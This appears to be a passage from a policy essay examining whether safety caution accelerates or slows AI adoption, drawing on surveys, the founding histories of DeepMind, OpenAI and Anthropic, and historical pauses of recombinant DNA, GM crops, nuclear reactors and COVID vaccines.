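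Strong public demand for safety rules doesn't show whether caution can speed AI up, either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical AI policies. Policies that put safety first did 12 points better than those that put innovation first, but the experiment did not test whether people would use more AI under the policies they preferred.

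### In medicine, the doctor's trust may matter more

Health care is among the slowest sectors to adopt AI. In the Melbourne survey, 43% to 47% of employees in health care, government and transport used AI at work, compared with 72% to 85% in technology, media and finance. Distrust of hospitals is unlikely to explain this, because people had more confidence in health care institutions to use AI well than in technology companies or their own government.

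Patients have doubts about the technology. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* surveyed about 13,500 people and found that 44% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. But patients seldom choose the software that reads their scans. A hospital buys it, a doctor decides whether to follow its advice, and both may have to answer for a mistake. Approval and professional guidelines give them a defense, so safeguards could speed adoption even if patients had never heard of them.

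Only modest evidence suggests that caution can speed a technology up. In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a study of 41 Austrian physicians, participants said that guidelines and scientific evidence would strengthen their trust in AI's accuracy and motivate them to use it. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 AI medical devices, according to Bracic and colleagues, so compulsory review has not prevented a large market from developing. That figure doesn't show how many of the devices doctors use, or how many there would have been without review. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* warns that its survey found associations rather than causes, and raises the possibility that trust drives demand for oversight.

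More trust in AI is not always better. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* reviews economic experiments in which people neglected good AI systems and relied too heavily on bad ones. In the Melbourne survey, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to check its work. A certificate that increases the use of a faulty system speeds up adoption, but it should not count as a success for caution.

### Fear of AI and the founding of three companies

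Fear of AI helped start the companies that now lead the field. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later, Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis and Legg had met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel helped fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who began to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays, also invested. So did Elon Musk, who said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

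OpenAI was partly a response to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December as a nonprofit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, promised it $30 million, a little over a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says it raised in donations.

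Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, largely to put more weight on safety. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, led the second, of $580 million. Both men had given money to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Altman has said that fear sped AI up. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a good position to know why it was started.

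Fear of AI affected DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic differently. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines since his youth, so the clearest effect of fear at DeepMind was to bring in money when few investors took that goal seriously. At OpenAI, fear was part of the reason for starting the company at all. Anthropic's founders were already building large models at OpenAI and would probably have continued, so their departure mainly added a competitor.

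Some safety research also turned out to be commercially useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgments of which of two behaviors was better. They wanted a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text generator into ChatGPT, an assistant that follows instructions.

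It is harder to show that warnings led governments to get involved. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation came from the narrative of a race with China, though people who fear superintelligence had helped spread the idea that AGI might arrive soon. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) offers a small piece of evidence on businesses. Employers who learned how much of certain jobs AI could automate became 9.4 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt it, but they did not change how many jobs they advertised. The experiment did not warn them of catastrophe, so it shows only that learning what AI can do can make businesses more interested in adopting it.

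### Would AI have advanced anyway?

The main ingredients of today's AI did not depend on people who feared it. A University of Toronto team won an image recognition contest in 2012 with a neural network trained on Nvidia's graphics chips, and technology companies rushed to hire neural network researchers. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots. Epoch AI's figures for the largest training runs also show no obvious jump after the founding of OpenAI or Anthropic.

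By the early 2020s, commercial investment far exceeded the donations and investments that fear had inspired. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than seven times what OpenAI says it raised in donations. Amazon and Google together promised Anthropic up to $6 billion in 2023. These investors would presumably have backed other AI companies if OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't existed.

But Microsoft and Amazon invested after the founders had shown what their models could do. Early money can greatly affect timing even if it is a small part of the eventual total. OpenAI was unusually willing to bet on making language models much larger, and GPT-3 persuaded others to follow in 2020.

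OpenAI's effect is easiest to see in product releases. Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within about ten weeks the company announced a rival chatbot. Google already had the technology, so OpenAI may have brought forward the public race by a year or two while advancing the underlying research by less. But a race for customers also attracts money for research, so OpenAI's effect on releases is difficult to separate from its effect on research.

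Fear of AI probably sped up the field somewhat, mostly between 2010 and 2022, and changed who led it. Supporters of the companies founded to make AI safer think the change of leaders was worth some acceleration, because other developers might have spent less on safety. They may be right, but the founders of those companies also created the competition that they now say makes it hard to slow down.

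### Four earlier technologies

Scientists, regulators and governments have paused other technologies, and the results varied widely.

| Pause | Who called it | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Leading researchers | 7 months | Research resumed under safety rules, and the first drug reached patients in 1982 |
| European approvals of genetically modified crops, 1998–2004 | National governments in the EU | More than 5 years | Approvals resumed, but European farmers grow very little |
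| US reactor licenses after Three Mile Island, 1979–80 | Federal regulator | Almost a year | Reactors under construction opened, but new orders stopped for decades |
| AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in Germany, France and Italy, March 2021 | National governments | About 4 days | Use resumed with much lower public confidence |
| Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in the US, April 2021 | Federal health agencies | 10 days | Use resumed but remained low |

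**Recombinant DNA** combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, such as putting cancer virus genes into bacteria, until they understood the dangers. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

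Those guidelines delayed some teams longer than the moratorium had. In 1978 Harvard researchers took their work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England to meet the containment requirements. The start-up Genentech made its insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines didn't restrict, and produced the hormone first. Patients could use it from 1982. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments for about seven months from 1976, then adopted its own safety law. The city became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Some people in the industry credit the clear local rules for this, although Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies in any case.

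**Genetically modified crops** are the clearest counterexample to the idea that safeguards increase trust and therefore use. The EU stopped approving new ones in 1998, after protests and a crisis over contaminated beef had damaged confidence in food regulation. Several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing the crops. The EU adopted those rules, then resumed approvals in May 2004. But supermarkets avoided products that would need labels, and in EU surveys support for genetically modified food fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010. European farmers outside Spain and Portugal still grow almost no modified crops, though Europe imports large amounts of modified soybeans for animal feed.

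Nuclear power was already in trouble when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs and interest rates were rising. Utilities canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. A pause in licensing after the accident ended in 1980, and more than 40 reactors already under construction later opened. The accident led to stricter rules that raised costs further, but it can't have caused a decline that began five years earlier.

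The best measurements of public confidence come from the vaccine pauses. Germany, France and Italy suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in mid-March 2021 because of rare blood clots, and resumed using it after the European regulator judged that its benefits outweighed the risks. YouGov found that the share of people who considered it unsafe had risen since February from 40% to 55% in Germany and from 43% to 61% in France. In Britain, which did not pause, 77% still thought it was safe, four points fewer than before. The difference suggests that the pauses reduced confidence more than the news about clots alone would have, although Britons may also have trusted the vaccine more because many had already had it and some were proud of it as a national achievement.

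The American pause seems to have reduced confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine without reducing people's willingness to be vaccinated in general. In April 2021, the health research organization KFF found that 46% of adults were confident in that vaccine's safety, compared with 69% for each of its two rivals. But the share who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose from 61% in March to 64% in April and 65% in May.

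Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) helped explain such mixed results with experiments on more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the US. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. Honest caution can therefore lose a product some users now but make people more likely to believe the next recommendation.

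### Why some pauses ended in wide use

A stated condition helps to end a pause if somebody can meet it soon. Berg's group asked for a conference, and the American health agencies needed a review of a small number of cases. California, by contrast, banned new reactors in 1976 until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and half a century later it still has not done so. Europe did meet the condition for ending its crop pause, but shoppers did not want the food even with the labels.

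It also matters who called the pause. Berg and his colleagues wanted to continue their research, and other scientists trusted them when they said it could resume. Critics would say that wanting to continue made them poor judges of the danger. European governments were responding to voters who didn't want the crops, and a new approval procedure didn't change those voters' minds. A respected regulator doesn't guarantee recovery either, as Johnson & Johnson found.

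People could see what they gained from a new medicine. Genetically modified crops mainly helped farmers, so European shoppers had little reason to accept even a small risk. One of the few exceptions was a cheap, clearly labelled tomato paste that British supermarkets sold from 1996. It sold well until opposition to modified food spread, and the shops withdrew it in 1999. Nuclear power also offered customers little visible benefit, since electricity from a reactor is no different to them from electricity made with coal.

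The availability of substitutes probably explains more than any other factor. Americans could choose two other vaccines, and Denmark permanently dropped AstraZeneca's because it had enough of the alternatives. European shoppers had ordinary food, and American utilities had coal and later cheap gas. France had little fuel of its own and kept building reactors after Three Mile Island. Recombinant DNA benefited from the loss of a substitute in 1985, when doctors stopped using growth hormone from human corpses because it had transmitted a fatal brain disease. American regulators approved a version made by bacteria the same year.

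These comparisons can't show how much any one factor matters, because there are so few cases and several explanations fit each one. They do suggest that the effect of a pause may depend on whether it covers one AI product or all of them. If Anthropic holds back a model, its customers can turn to OpenAI, much as Americans turned to other vaccines, and total use of AI may hardly change. If a hospital suspends every AI system that reads scans, radiologists have to do that work instead. The hospital may return to AI quickly if it is short of radiologists, or manage without it for years if it has enough.
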